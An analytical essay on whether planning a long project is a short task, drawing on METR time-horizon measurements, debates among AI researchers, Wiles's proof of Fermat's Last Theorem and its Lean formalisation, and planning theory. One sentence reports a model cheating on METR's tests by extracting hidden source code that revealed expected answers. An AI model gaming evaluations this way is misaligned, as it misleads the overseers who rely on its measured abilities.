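# Is planning a long project a much shorter task than carrying it out?

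## What a plan is and three ways it can be short

A plan is an account, written before the work it covers, of what the people or machines on a project will do, in what pieces and in what order. Writing it often takes hours or days, while the work takes weeks or months. Some people infer from this that an AI system able to do only short tasks could still run a long project by planning it in short sessions and handing out the pieces. Whether that follows depends on what "short" means.

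### A month of software work

Suppose an online shop keeps its customer accounts in an old database and wants to move them to a new one without closing the shop. The move will take 160 hours, a month of one engineer's time. Before it starts, an engineer who knows the shop's systems spends two days, or 16 hours, on a design document, which sets out the approach and ends with a list of tasks. (The project is invented and the hours are round numbers.) Part of the list looks like this:

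- **Move customer accounts to the new database (160 hours)**
  - 1\. Find every program that reads or changes accounts (20 hours)
  - 2\. Build the new database (30 hours)
  - 3\. Copy the accounts and keep the two databases in step (50 hours)
    - 3.1 Write the program that copies accounts (14 hours)
    - 3.2 Send every new change to both databases (16 hours)
    - 3.3 Write a nightly comparison of the two databases (12 hours)
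    - 3.4 Run the full copy and repair the differences (8 hours)
  - 4\. Switch the programs over, one at a time (40 hours)
  - 5\. Retire the old database (20 hours)

The engineer has written under task 3.3: "A script reads every account from both databases at night and lists those that differ in name, address or order history. Test it on a copy with twenty planted differences. The task is finished when the script lists all twenty and nothing else."

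A list like this is a **work breakdown**, a plan arranged as a tree, with the project at the top and tasks small enough to hand out at the bottom. Task 3.3 is at the bottom because a colleague could do it from those few lines and would know when to stop. The **planner** is the person or AI system that writes the plan, and the **executor** is the one that carries out its tasks. Here one engineer might be both, or she might hand task 3.3 to a colleague or an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer).

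Suppose she decided in the document that an email address would identify each account. In the third week, the nightly comparison finds several hundred families whose members share an email address, and the new database has merged their accounts. She picks a different identifier, rewrites parts of steps 2 and 3.1, and delays step 4 by a week. This is **replanning**, which means changing the plan during execution because of what execution showed.

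### Writing time, look-ahead and prior work

The **writing time** of a plan is the number of working hours from receiving the brief to finishing the plan. For the shop it is 16 hours, a tenth of the time the work will take. People usually mean writing time when they call planning short.

**Look-ahead** is the stretch of later work whose results the planner must predict correctly for the plan to succeed. The engineer chose the identifier before hour one. The full copy, at about hour 92, is the first serious test of that choice, and the programs in step 4 keep testing it until hour 140. Once she has retired the old database, a mistake is very hard to undo. So she had to be right about a month of work, no matter how quickly she wrote the plan. She could have shortened the look-ahead by planning only step 1 in detail and leaving the rest as headings until she had seen the data, though she would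 then have needed more planning sessions later. Decisions that are easy to reverse also shorten it. If she could change the identifier in ten minutes, it would hardly matter whether she had predicted the shared addresses.

The plan also relies on **prior work**, which is whatever the planner or others had already built, tried or learned. She may have spent six years with the shop's systems and watched an earlier move fail. She may be counting on a copying tool that took a colleague three months to write. The 16 hours include none of this. A new hire with the same brief would have to read the code, ask around and perhaps build a trial version before she could write the same document, so some of the prior work would become part of her writing time. The time spent writing a plan therefore means little unless we know who the planner was and what she had to go on.

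The plan took two days to write, has to be right about a month of work, and may draw on years of experience. An AI system could be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. It can write a document of this length in minutes, and its training has given it a good deal of general knowledge about databases, but it lacks the experience of someone who has spent six years at the shop.

### How METR measures the length of a task

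The length of task an AI system can do is usually measured by its **time horizon**. This is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete its tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. According to a summary of the 2025 paper on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid these people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. Counting only successful times biases the sample towards people who persisted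 and succeeded. METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their own jobs, because someone who does similar work every day would know more about the task at the start.

Then METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In simplified notation the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that people need for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is a positive number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter.

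An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, not on how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

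METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. By this standard, if the engineer's work breakdown had cut the move into independent pieces, the move would not have been a 160-hour task. It is a long task to the extent that the pieces affect one another, as they did when the full copy in step 3 undid a decision in step 2.

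### Why length is not difficulty

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at the tasks in its own collection, and observed that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

But this is a correlation across many tasks, and individual tasks can depart far from it. Checking ten thousand postal addresses by hand would take weeks but is easy. The engineer chose the identifier in a few minutes, but it was the hardest thing in the document to get right. The kind of work also makes a large difference. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed internal research tasks without help 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when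 writing code for the systems that serve its models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Work can be difficult for reasons that have little to do with its length. The 2025 paper has an appendix on "messiness", which emptysqua.re describes as sixteen factors that make AI systems do worse, including irreversible mistakes and success that is hard to measure. Most of METR's original tasks contain little of this. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the whole measure, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: software scores them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few have limited resources or can be failed by a single error. A design document is messy in nearly all these respects. No test can pass or fail it when it is finished, and its errors come to light late, when they are hard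 to fix.

In its November 2026 update, METR added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation is much closer to planning a month of work than fixing a bug is, though it is not the same task. Even so, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where a year earlier it had put every model clearly below.

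### The current figure

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The shop's design document also happens to take 16 hours to write. The author and investor Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours.

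Estimates at this end of the scale are highly uncertain. METR had run short of tasks that the best models could not do, and without such tasks it is hard to put an upper limit on a horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR also had few measured human times. When it enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

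On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks in its collection. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and most of the human times behind them are estimates. If they are right, the horizon is near 40 hours, and two more doublings, over a little more than seven months, would bring it to the 160 hours of the shop's project.

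Measurements on real work are far lower. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam calculates from company data that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The gap between what current systems do reliably and a month-long project may therefore be closing quickly or still be very wide, depending on which kind of work one counts.

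Part of the disagreement is about whose hours these are. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the field may be much faster, by as much as ten times on an estimate that Naam reports. The shop's engineer wrote her document in 16 hours with six years behind her, and a contractor might need several weeks. It would therefore be a mistake to set her 16 hours beside a 16-hour horizon and conclude that the model could have written the plan. (The contractor would also take longer over the work itself, so the ratio between planning and doing might not change much.)

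This matters for judging risk because people use time horizons to estimate what an AI system could do by itself, and METR tends to give priority to evaluations that help with this. If planning is short in every sense that counts, a system with a horizon of a few hours could run a project of months, such as a three-month campaign to break into a company's network. Its measured horizon would then understate what it can do and the risk it poses. If only the writing time is short, the same system could produce a tidy work breakdown in an afternoon, but the project would fail in the third week over something like a shared email address.

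## The argument that planning is a short task, and the objections to it

The argument has no single author. Several people have put forward parts of it in online discussions, often while arguing about something else. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost any long project divides into short tasks, and people can do each task without knowing the whole project.
2. Finding this division and writing it down is itself a short task.
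3. An AI system can learn to do this well from short-term training, without carrying out long projects and waiting for the results.
4. When execution turns up something that the plan did not foresee, the planner can repair the plan in another short session.
5. Therefore, an AI system that can do only short tasks can run a long project.

### Who holds the premises

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the claim about dividing projects in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. He thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people much longer than a year, but he thinks they "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require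 full global context".

A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar claim about hours. The reader supposed that at some time horizon T, an orchestrator (an AI system that hands out work to others) should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour pieces. The system could then do tasks far longer than T, at least when they are well specified and don't need much computing. The reader guessed, weakly, that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. For this to work, either T has to be the horizon at a success rate near 100%, or the orchestrator has to notice when a piece has failed. If each piece had a 50% chance of success and nobody checked them, all the pieces of a twenty-piece project would succeed about once in a million attempts.

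The other premises come mostly from Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued in an essay that AI systems' main advantage will be in fairly short tasks, and that systems which learn from short tasks need not acquire long-term goals. Marks asked them to imagine an agent that writes a plan for a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, and then starts again with a new plan. Writing the plan and carrying out its first step are both short-term goals, but the agent would behave as if it were pursuing long-term profit. In his exchange with Edelman (*All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong), Marks added that people could plausibly use human predictions to train a system to write such plans at a human level.

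Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defended the idea that planning is short with an example from fiction. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had listed a long book series with lots of foreshadowing among the things AI was not yet good at. Christiano replied that an author can first decide what will happen, and then write the story and include hints of it. He asked Soares whether those steps were supposed to be hard, or whether the hard part was having the idea of working that way. (The two were really arguing about whether a system that can finish long tasks must also want things.)

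Christiano's method works for a novel because the novelist decides what happens. If she notes that the gardener is the murderer, she can't discover later that she was wrong. The engineer at the online shop could have noted on the first day that every customer has a separate email address, but that would have been false, because in several hundred families people shared an address.

Ngo does not accept the conclusion for systems that can work only for hours. On his scale, supervising a large project and founding a startup are tasks for a one-month AGI. He predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any individual human at writing effective multi-step plans across many domains, but that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. He also thought writing down plans "doesn't get you very far", because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens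 and try again.

### Does the project divide?

The clearest objection to the premise about division comes from a discussion below Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a sceptical forecast of AI progress. One participant proposed a test in which Alice is fired partway through a long project and replaced by Bob, a smart generalist who is new to it. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes, the project is "tag-team-able", and the participant expected future AI systems to manage projects of this kind. In other projects, a worker builds up, over weeks and months, a large stock of connected facts that exist nowhere else, such as who is responsible for what, which constraints are real, and which parts of the company's own software depend on which. An AI system has to fit all these facts into the text it can take in at one time, and the participant expected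 it to struggle.

Ruthenis doubted that many real projects are clean. He also pointed out that even if a project is clean, the person doing it may not know that, because she hasn't yet seen how it ends. To decide at each step what to keep in mind and what to forget, she may need to understand all the connections that the clean version leaves out.

The shop's project fits this description. After finishing it, the engineer could write a list of steps that Bob could have followed easily: give every account its own number, copy the accounts, compare the two databases, and switch the programs over. In the second week, though, she knows dozens of odd things about the old database, such as dates in the wrong format, customers with two surnames, and families who share an email address. If she leaves then, she will put a few of these in her notes, and she can't tell which of the dozens will soon delay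 the project by a week.

In *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies*, Ruthenis says that time is a good proxy for what makes a project hard, but that the core of the difficulty is "inferential distance", or roughly how far the ideas a worker now needs have moved from those she started with. If he is right, a month of research may not divide into shorter tasks at all, while a month of checking postal addresses divides easily because the worker needs nothing on the last day that she didn't know on the first.

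One reply in the same discussion was that this may not matter much, because AI systems that could do only the projects Bob could take over might already speed up AI research significantly. Another was that organisations divide work all the time. Bureaucracies keep essential services running, and we underrate them because their successes don't make the news. Another participant objected that real bureaucracies function because the people in them can ignore a bad division of the work and do what is useful. A colleague who has task 3.3, the nightly comparison, might notice the shared addresses and tell the engineer. An AI agent with the same few lines of instructions might write a good comparison script without mentioning the addresses.

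Markets and production lines show that some work divides very well. A critic of the general claim accepted both examples, and was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But the critic observed that a single piece that won't divide is enough to make the whole approach fail. If 150 of the shop's 160 hours split into two-hour tasks and the last ten don't, an AI system limited to two hours can't finish the move.

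### Finding the division

A short plan for dividing up a project might exist but still take years to find. A commenter on Ngo's post made this objection about mathematics, where "finding the right decomposition is often the hard part". The commenter thought a system with the reasoning of an average mathematics undergraduate and vastly superhuman speed would probably match a mathematician given one year, but doubted it would match one given fifty.

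The premise that planning is short is weak if its only support is that finished plans are short documents that people wrote quickly. Most of the effort may have gone into work done before the writing, just as a safe's combination can be hard to find even though it takes only a few seconds to write down.

In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave an example from when he helped to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He spent a month or two working out how to think about the device, and developed a set of concepts specific to it. After that, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he needed only about a second to see the good and bad consequences and start on ways around the bad ones, even though he had never considered the question before. Byrnes argued that the important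 ability was the one he had used to develop those concepts.

Ngo replied that his framework already covers this. On his account, an AI system needs to be a one-month AGI to do a month of new lidar research, and it is unfair to compare the system with an expert on questions that the expert has just spent a month studying. That way of counting seems reasonable, but it weakens the premise that planning is short, because a plan that its author could write only after two months with a new device becomes a two-month task for anyone who hasn't had those months. Another commenter argued that becoming an expert, such as a surgeon, is also a task that takes longer than a year. That task seems hard to divide up and delegate.

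AI systems start with knowledge from their training. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that future systems will learn from about a trillion. By those figures, training would give a system as much text as half a million years of work. That may be all the prior work needed for a plan that draws on general knowledge of databases. But Byrnes chose his lidar as an example because nothing on the internet closely resembled it. Ngo was unsure how much such cases matter, since most human knowledge is on the internet.

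### Judging a plan before the results are in

Edelman asked Marks why he called writing a plan for long-term profit a short-term goal. Edelman would call it a long-term goal, because even if the agent finishes the plan in an afternoon, whether it has succeeded depends on what the company earns years later, which depends on the behaviour of a very complex system.

Marks answered that the training would never use those earnings. People could collect many human-written plans, label them by quality, and train a system to imitate the good ones. The system would then learn to predict what a good planner would write, which it can do in one sitting. Marks thought it could plausibly become as good as a human expert. Edelman accepted that this might be an interesting middle ground, because the reward would depend on predicted rather than actual consequences, but the system still seemed to him closer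 to a long-term agent. Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish how long a plan takes to write, which Marks was talking about, from how far ahead it has to be right, which was Edelman's concern.

Barak and Edelman had a reason to think that training on real long-term results would be hard. Suppose an agent takes H steps before it receives any reward, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets through to a reward is

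(1 − p)^H

With a 1% risk of failure at each step, the agent gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 500 steps only about 0.7% of the time. It would learn very little from nearly all of the 500-step runs. Marks's proposal avoids this problem because the agent receives feedback as soon as it has written the plan.

But someone has to supply the quality labels. If experts rate the plans, the system learns to write plans that experts like. They would probably have given the shop's design document a good rating, since nothing in it revealed the shared email addresses. Labels based on how the projects turned out contain the information we want, but each one requires someone to carry out a month of work. Past projects could provide some of these labels, and they would be prior work on a very large scale.

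Christiano raised a similar difficulty about code in his comments on the essay. You can judge an AI system's code by reading it or by running it. He thought running it helps a great deal, especially when the engineers are so skilled that you can no longer judge their decisions yourself. Running a program may take only a minute, but testing a plan for a month of work this way means spending a month carrying it out.

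There are ways to get feedback sooner. In the discussion of Soares's views, one commenter imagined an AI system with a six-month objective and a human who reviews its actions an hour at a time, rating each hour by how much it seems to help. The commenter expected these ratings to differ considerably from what would best achieve the objective, and thought it unclear how much this would reduce performance. I don't see how anyone could settle that question by argument.

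### When something unexpected happens

Soares's own objection is that the full plan of a long project would be too big for anyone to write. His example is someone doing experiments in biology. A complete plan would have to say what to do after every possible result of the first experiment, then after every possible result of each experiment that might follow. If every experiment has b possible results and the project has n experiments in a row, the plan needs b^n branches. With three results and twenty experiments, that is about 3.5 billion branches.

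The thinking such a plan requires is a bigger problem than its size. When an experiment gives a surprising result, the scientist often has to rethink what she is studying. To plan for this in advance, she would have to do that rethinking for every surprise that might happen, including the billions that never will. Soares compares this to chess, where no program could tell you all your moves before the game begins. A better plan is to do some experiments and think about the results you get. That plan takes one line to write, but it leaves nearly all of the work to whoever does the thinking later.

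A commenter replied that you can ask the planner again each time something happens. The twenty experiments then need about twenty planning sessions, because only one branch of the tree comes true. Marks's agent already does this. It carries out only the first step of a plan before it writes another. I think this reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection, because Soares's argument rules out a complete plan at the start, which the premise about repair doesn't require.

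It does change the claim about time, however. If the planner has to come back twenty times, we have to add up all twenty sessions before we compare planning with execution. The later sessions may not be short, because by the fifteenth experiment the planner has to take in whatever mattered in the first fourteen. She can do this in minutes if a page of notes is enough, but if she needs to remember why the fourth experiment failed, and what everyone believed about the cells before the ninth, she is in the same position as Bob on his first morning. The premise about repair therefore depends on the premise about division.

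### Testing Ngo's example

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 to have a proof, but nobody else found one for more than 350 years.

The route that finally worked began with a curve. In the mid-1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey supposed that the theorem was false, so that a^p + b^p = c^p for some prime p of at least 5, and used the numbers to write down the equation

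y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p)

This is an elliptic curve, a type of curve that mathematicians had studied for other reasons. They had conjectured since the 1950s and 1960s that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", which means roughly that a highly symmetrical function, known as a modular form, encodes how many solutions its equation has in the arithmetic of remainders for each prime. Frey suggested that his curve would be too strange to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out precisely what someone would have to prove to show this, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. If we write the result as a work breakdown, it looks like this:

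- **Prove Fermat's Last Theorem**
  - 1\. Show that any counterexample would produce a Frey curve (done)
  - 2\. Show that a Frey curve can't be modular (done)
  - 3\. Show that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind is modular (open)

This partly supports Ngo. Someone could work on the open step without knowing anything about Fermat. The list is very short, and once Frey had the idea, he could explain it in a lecture. But the idea relied on decades of work on elliptic curves and modular forms, and generations of mathematicians had looked at the problem without finding it.

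The open step also took much longer than a year. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years from 1986, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in June 1993. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that this version contained an error and that Wiles needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete the proof, which appeared in 1995. The repair took about a year.

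The way they repaired it counts against the idea that each piece can be worked on independently of the rest. Wiles had spent years on an approach based on Iwasawa theory before giving it up in 1991 for a newer method developed by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. The gap was in the part that used the newer method. In September 1994 he saw that the reason this method failed was just what he needed to make the old approach work. A stranger given only the faulty step would have tried to mend the newer method, with no reason to think about an approach Wiles had dropped three years earlier.

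Ngo chose the example of Wiles's proof, but the record fits the commenter's objection better than it fits Ngo's claim. The finished proof divides into lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one, but Wiles needed most of eight years to find out which lemmas to prove. One case can't refute a claim about what is "almost always" possible, and Ngo allows that global context often helps people. Wiles also worked mostly alone, so we can't tell what a thousand experts with a year each would have done with the open step.

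### Formalising a proof that already exists

Mathematicians have since taken on a second project about the same theorem, which is to formalise its proof by writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem for several years. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, his project published an 86-page blueprint and recruited mathematicians from around the world. Such a blueprint splits a proof into small statements and records which depend on which, so that volunteers can each take one. It is an unusually detailed work breakdown, and Buzzard's group could write it because other people had already found a proof.

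On 4 September 2026, before the volunteers had finished, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof. Buzzard congratulated the company on his blog the same day, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and explained that the model had followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original argument, rather than the modern proof his own project was following.

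TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports Anthropic's account that the formalization took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, adds that dozens of agents worked in parallel and wrote about six billion tokens. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final version.

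Less than 3% of the theorems the agents proved went unused. That is very little waste for a project of this size, and it suggests that they had a fairly good idea of what they needed to prove. But the figure leaves out everything they tried and failed to prove. It may also make the plan look better than it was, because Anthropic had already made several attempts, which TechRadar reports contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

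This is good evidence for the premise about division. A project that people expected to take years split into tens of thousands of pieces that separate agents could work on at once. This is also some evidence that AI systems can do part of the dividing. Wiles's 129-page proof doesn't list 29,500 theorems, so the agents had to fill in what human readers take for granted. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with its sources. The proof follows the broad strategy of Frey, Serre, Ribet and Wiles, but some intermediate results cover only Frey curves where the papers prove something more general. An agent makes a small planning decision when it proves only as much as the next step needs.

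Mereja reports that the first attempt with many agents stalled when the agents lost track of the state of the project. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which, so that agents can work without overwriting each other. The project needed a record of the full context that every agent could consult, even though no single agent needed all of it.

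Two things made this project easier to divide than most. The agents knew from the start that the route led to a proof, because people had checked it three decades earlier. Lean also checks each piece as soon as an agent finishes it, so a mistake in the reasoning can't go unnoticed for three weeks, though a poor choice of definition can. Such a choice is the closest equivalent in Lean to the problem with the shop's email addresses. Wiles had neither advantage between 1986 and 1993, since he didn't know whether his route would work and learned of the error only after he had announced the proof.

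### What evidence would bear on each premise

All four premises are at least partly empirical. The premise about division is trivially true in one sense, because any project can be divided if each new worker first learns everything the last one knew. The factual question is how much a newcomer has to learn. We could run the Alice and Bob test on real projects by replacing the worker at random points and counting the hours lost. We can learn little about this from scores on today's standard tasks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. He adds that it is unclear whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who still gets feedback from a manager, or could do the job alone.

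Projects that nobody has completed before are useful for testing the premise that finding the division takes little time, provided the planning time includes the planner's failed attempts and learning. A test that supplies the division can't show how long it takes to find. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* describes an experiment in which mathematicians gave language models lemmas from their own unpublished papers to prove. This is a fair test of whether a model can prove a lemma, but the mathematicians had already worked out which lemmas to prove.

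Success on open problems is better evidence, though we have to be careful with it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 and concerns when a function's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. This makes it harder to argue that AI systems can only follow routes that people have laid out. But a problem can stay open for 87 years and still have a short solution, so its age doesn't tell us how much planning the solution took. We also need to know how often AI systems fail. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published three months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

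Soares has suggested a cleaner test, though for a different question. He would train a model only on text from before 1990 and see whether it arrives at certain ideas about AI that people had later. One could similarly train a model on mathematics up to 1983 and ask it how to attack Fermat's Last Theorem. If it proposed something like Frey's curve within a few hours, the commenter's objection would be much weaker.

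Whether Marks's agent has a "long-term goal" is mostly a question of words, but whether it could learn to plan well is something we can investigate by experiment. We could ask experts to rate plans on the day the planners finish them, then compare the ratings with how the projects turn out. If the ratings predict the results well, people can train AI systems on the ratings without waiting for the projects to end. If the ratings predict the results badly, a system trained on them will write plans that impress experts but fail at about the usual rate.

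Testing the premise about repair requires records of how often planners change their plans, how long each session takes, and whether the sessions get longer as a project goes on. A system that can work for an hour can plan a project that needs forty replanning sessions of an hour each. It can't if the sessions grow from an hour for the first to a week for the fortieth because the planner has to reread everything that has happened.

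## How planning effort grows with the size of a project, in theory

Suppose every piece above the bottom of a work breakdown has exactly b parts, and the tree ends in N tasks. If a planner divides one piece in each session, the number of planning sessions is

(N − 1) / (b − 1)

because each session replaces one piece with b pieces, and the count has to rise from 1 to N. Cut into tasks of 2.5 hours, the shop's 160-hour project has 64 of them. With b = 4 there is one session at the top, four below it and sixteen below those, which makes 21. If each lasts an hour, planning takes 21 hours, or 13% of the work, and nobody plans for more than an hour at a stretch.

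A project of 10,240 hours, about five years of one person's work, has 4,096 such tasks and needs 1,365 planning sessions. Each session still takes an hour, and together they are still 13% of the work. On these assumptions, total planning time grows in proportion to the project, while the longest session stays the same length. The total matters to someone paying for the project, but the longest session matters more for an AI system that can do only short tasks.

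Sessions get longer as b rises, because the planner has to check how the pieces affect one another, and four pieces make six pairs while eight make 28. Suppose a session takes half an hour of reading plus five minutes for each pair (these figures are invented). The 64 tasks then cost:

| Pieces per session (b) | Sessions | Pairs in each session | Length of each session | Total planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
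| 2 | 63 | 1 | 35 minutes | 37 hours |
| 4 | 21 | 6 | 1 hour | 21 hours |
| 8 | 9 | 28 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 26 hours |
| 64 | 1 | 2,016 | 168.5 hours | 168.5 hours |

With b = 2, planners spend most of their time reading. With b = 64, the single session takes longer than the project.

A more doubtful assumption is that dividing 160 hours of work takes one hour, just as dividing ten hours does. If a session instead takes 5% of the time needed for the work it divides, the top session lasts 8 hours, the next four last 2 hours each, and the last sixteen last half an hour each. The total is 24 hours, close to the earlier total. But the longest session now grows with the project, to 32 hours for a 640-hour project and to 512 hours, or about three months, for the five-year one. The argument that planning is short therefore depends on top-level planning staying easy as the project grows. That is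 plausible if the top-level planner can safely ignore the details below.

### When a session goes wrong

If each session has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 21 are right is 0.95^21, or about 34%. For the whole tree to have a 95% chance of being right, each session would need a 99.8% chance. If instead the mistakes all come from one misunderstanding, the chance of a faultless tree is closer to 95%, but a faulty tree will probably be wrong in many places.

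A fault in the plan needn't sink the project if someone notices it and replans. The cost depends on where the fault is. A wrong top-level plan discovered halfway can waste up to 80 hours. In one of the four 40-hour pieces, a mistake discovered halfway wastes up to 20 hours, and in a ten-hour piece up to 5. At a 5% error rate the expected waste is therefore at most

0.05 × 80 + 4 × 0.05 × 20 + 16 × 0.05 × 5 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 hours

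if we ignore further mistakes during the repairs. Planning and waste together come to 33 hours, about a fifth of the work, which most managers would accept. The average hides a good deal, though. One project in twenty has a wrong top-level plan, and the estimate assumes that people find such a mistake as early, relative to the work it affects, as they find a small one. If every mistake stays hidden until the work below it is finished, the expected waste doubles to 24 hours.

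### Known milestones

This arithmetic assumes that a planner can find a good division in an hour. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that dates from around 1970, have studied how much work it takes to find a plan. Their programs take a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and search for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal.

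If three actions are possible at every step and the shortest plan has 12 steps, a blind search may have to go through 3^12 = 531,441 sequences. If the program also knows three intermediate goals, spaced three steps apart, it can run four separate searches of 3^3 = 27 sequences, or 108 in total. For a plan of 24 steps, the figures are about 282 billion and 216. Doubling the length of the plan squares the work without intermediate goals, but only doubles it with them. Richard Korf analysed this saving in 1987. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, extended the analysis to several agents working at the same time and found that the search can then become logarithmic. Similarly, with sixteen planners available, the 21 sessions in the planning tree take three hours of elapsed time, one for each level.

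The figure of 108 does not include the work of finding the milestones. A planner who has a hundred candidates for each of the three milestones and tries combinations blindly has a million to try, which is more than the original search. This illustrates the commenter's objection to Ngo that finding a division can take more work than the division saves, even when it saves an enormous amount.

Sometimes the obvious milestones don't divide the problem into independent parts. Korf (1985) gives the example of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to put each piece in its place, but every known method has to move pieces out of place again after they have reached it. Someone who planned never to move a finished piece would get stuck. Korf's remedy was to learn longer sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces and then restore them, so the planner needs to do some work before the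 subgoals become useful.

### Filling in an abstract plan

Planners can find milestones by first solving a simplified version of the problem. Suppose some friends want to get a piano into a fourth-floor flat. They ignore the width of the stairs and plan to bring it to the building, carry it up and put it in the living room. These three steps become milestones, and the friends then fill in the details between them, such as taking the front door off its hinges. If the stairs turn out to be too narrow, adding detail can't fix the plan, and they have to make a new high-level plan, perhaps one that uses a crane.

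In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) named the condition under which a planner never has to revise a higher level because of something lower down. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, every abstract plan can be filled in to give one. This would justify the hour at the top of the tree, because the top-level planner could safely ignore the details.

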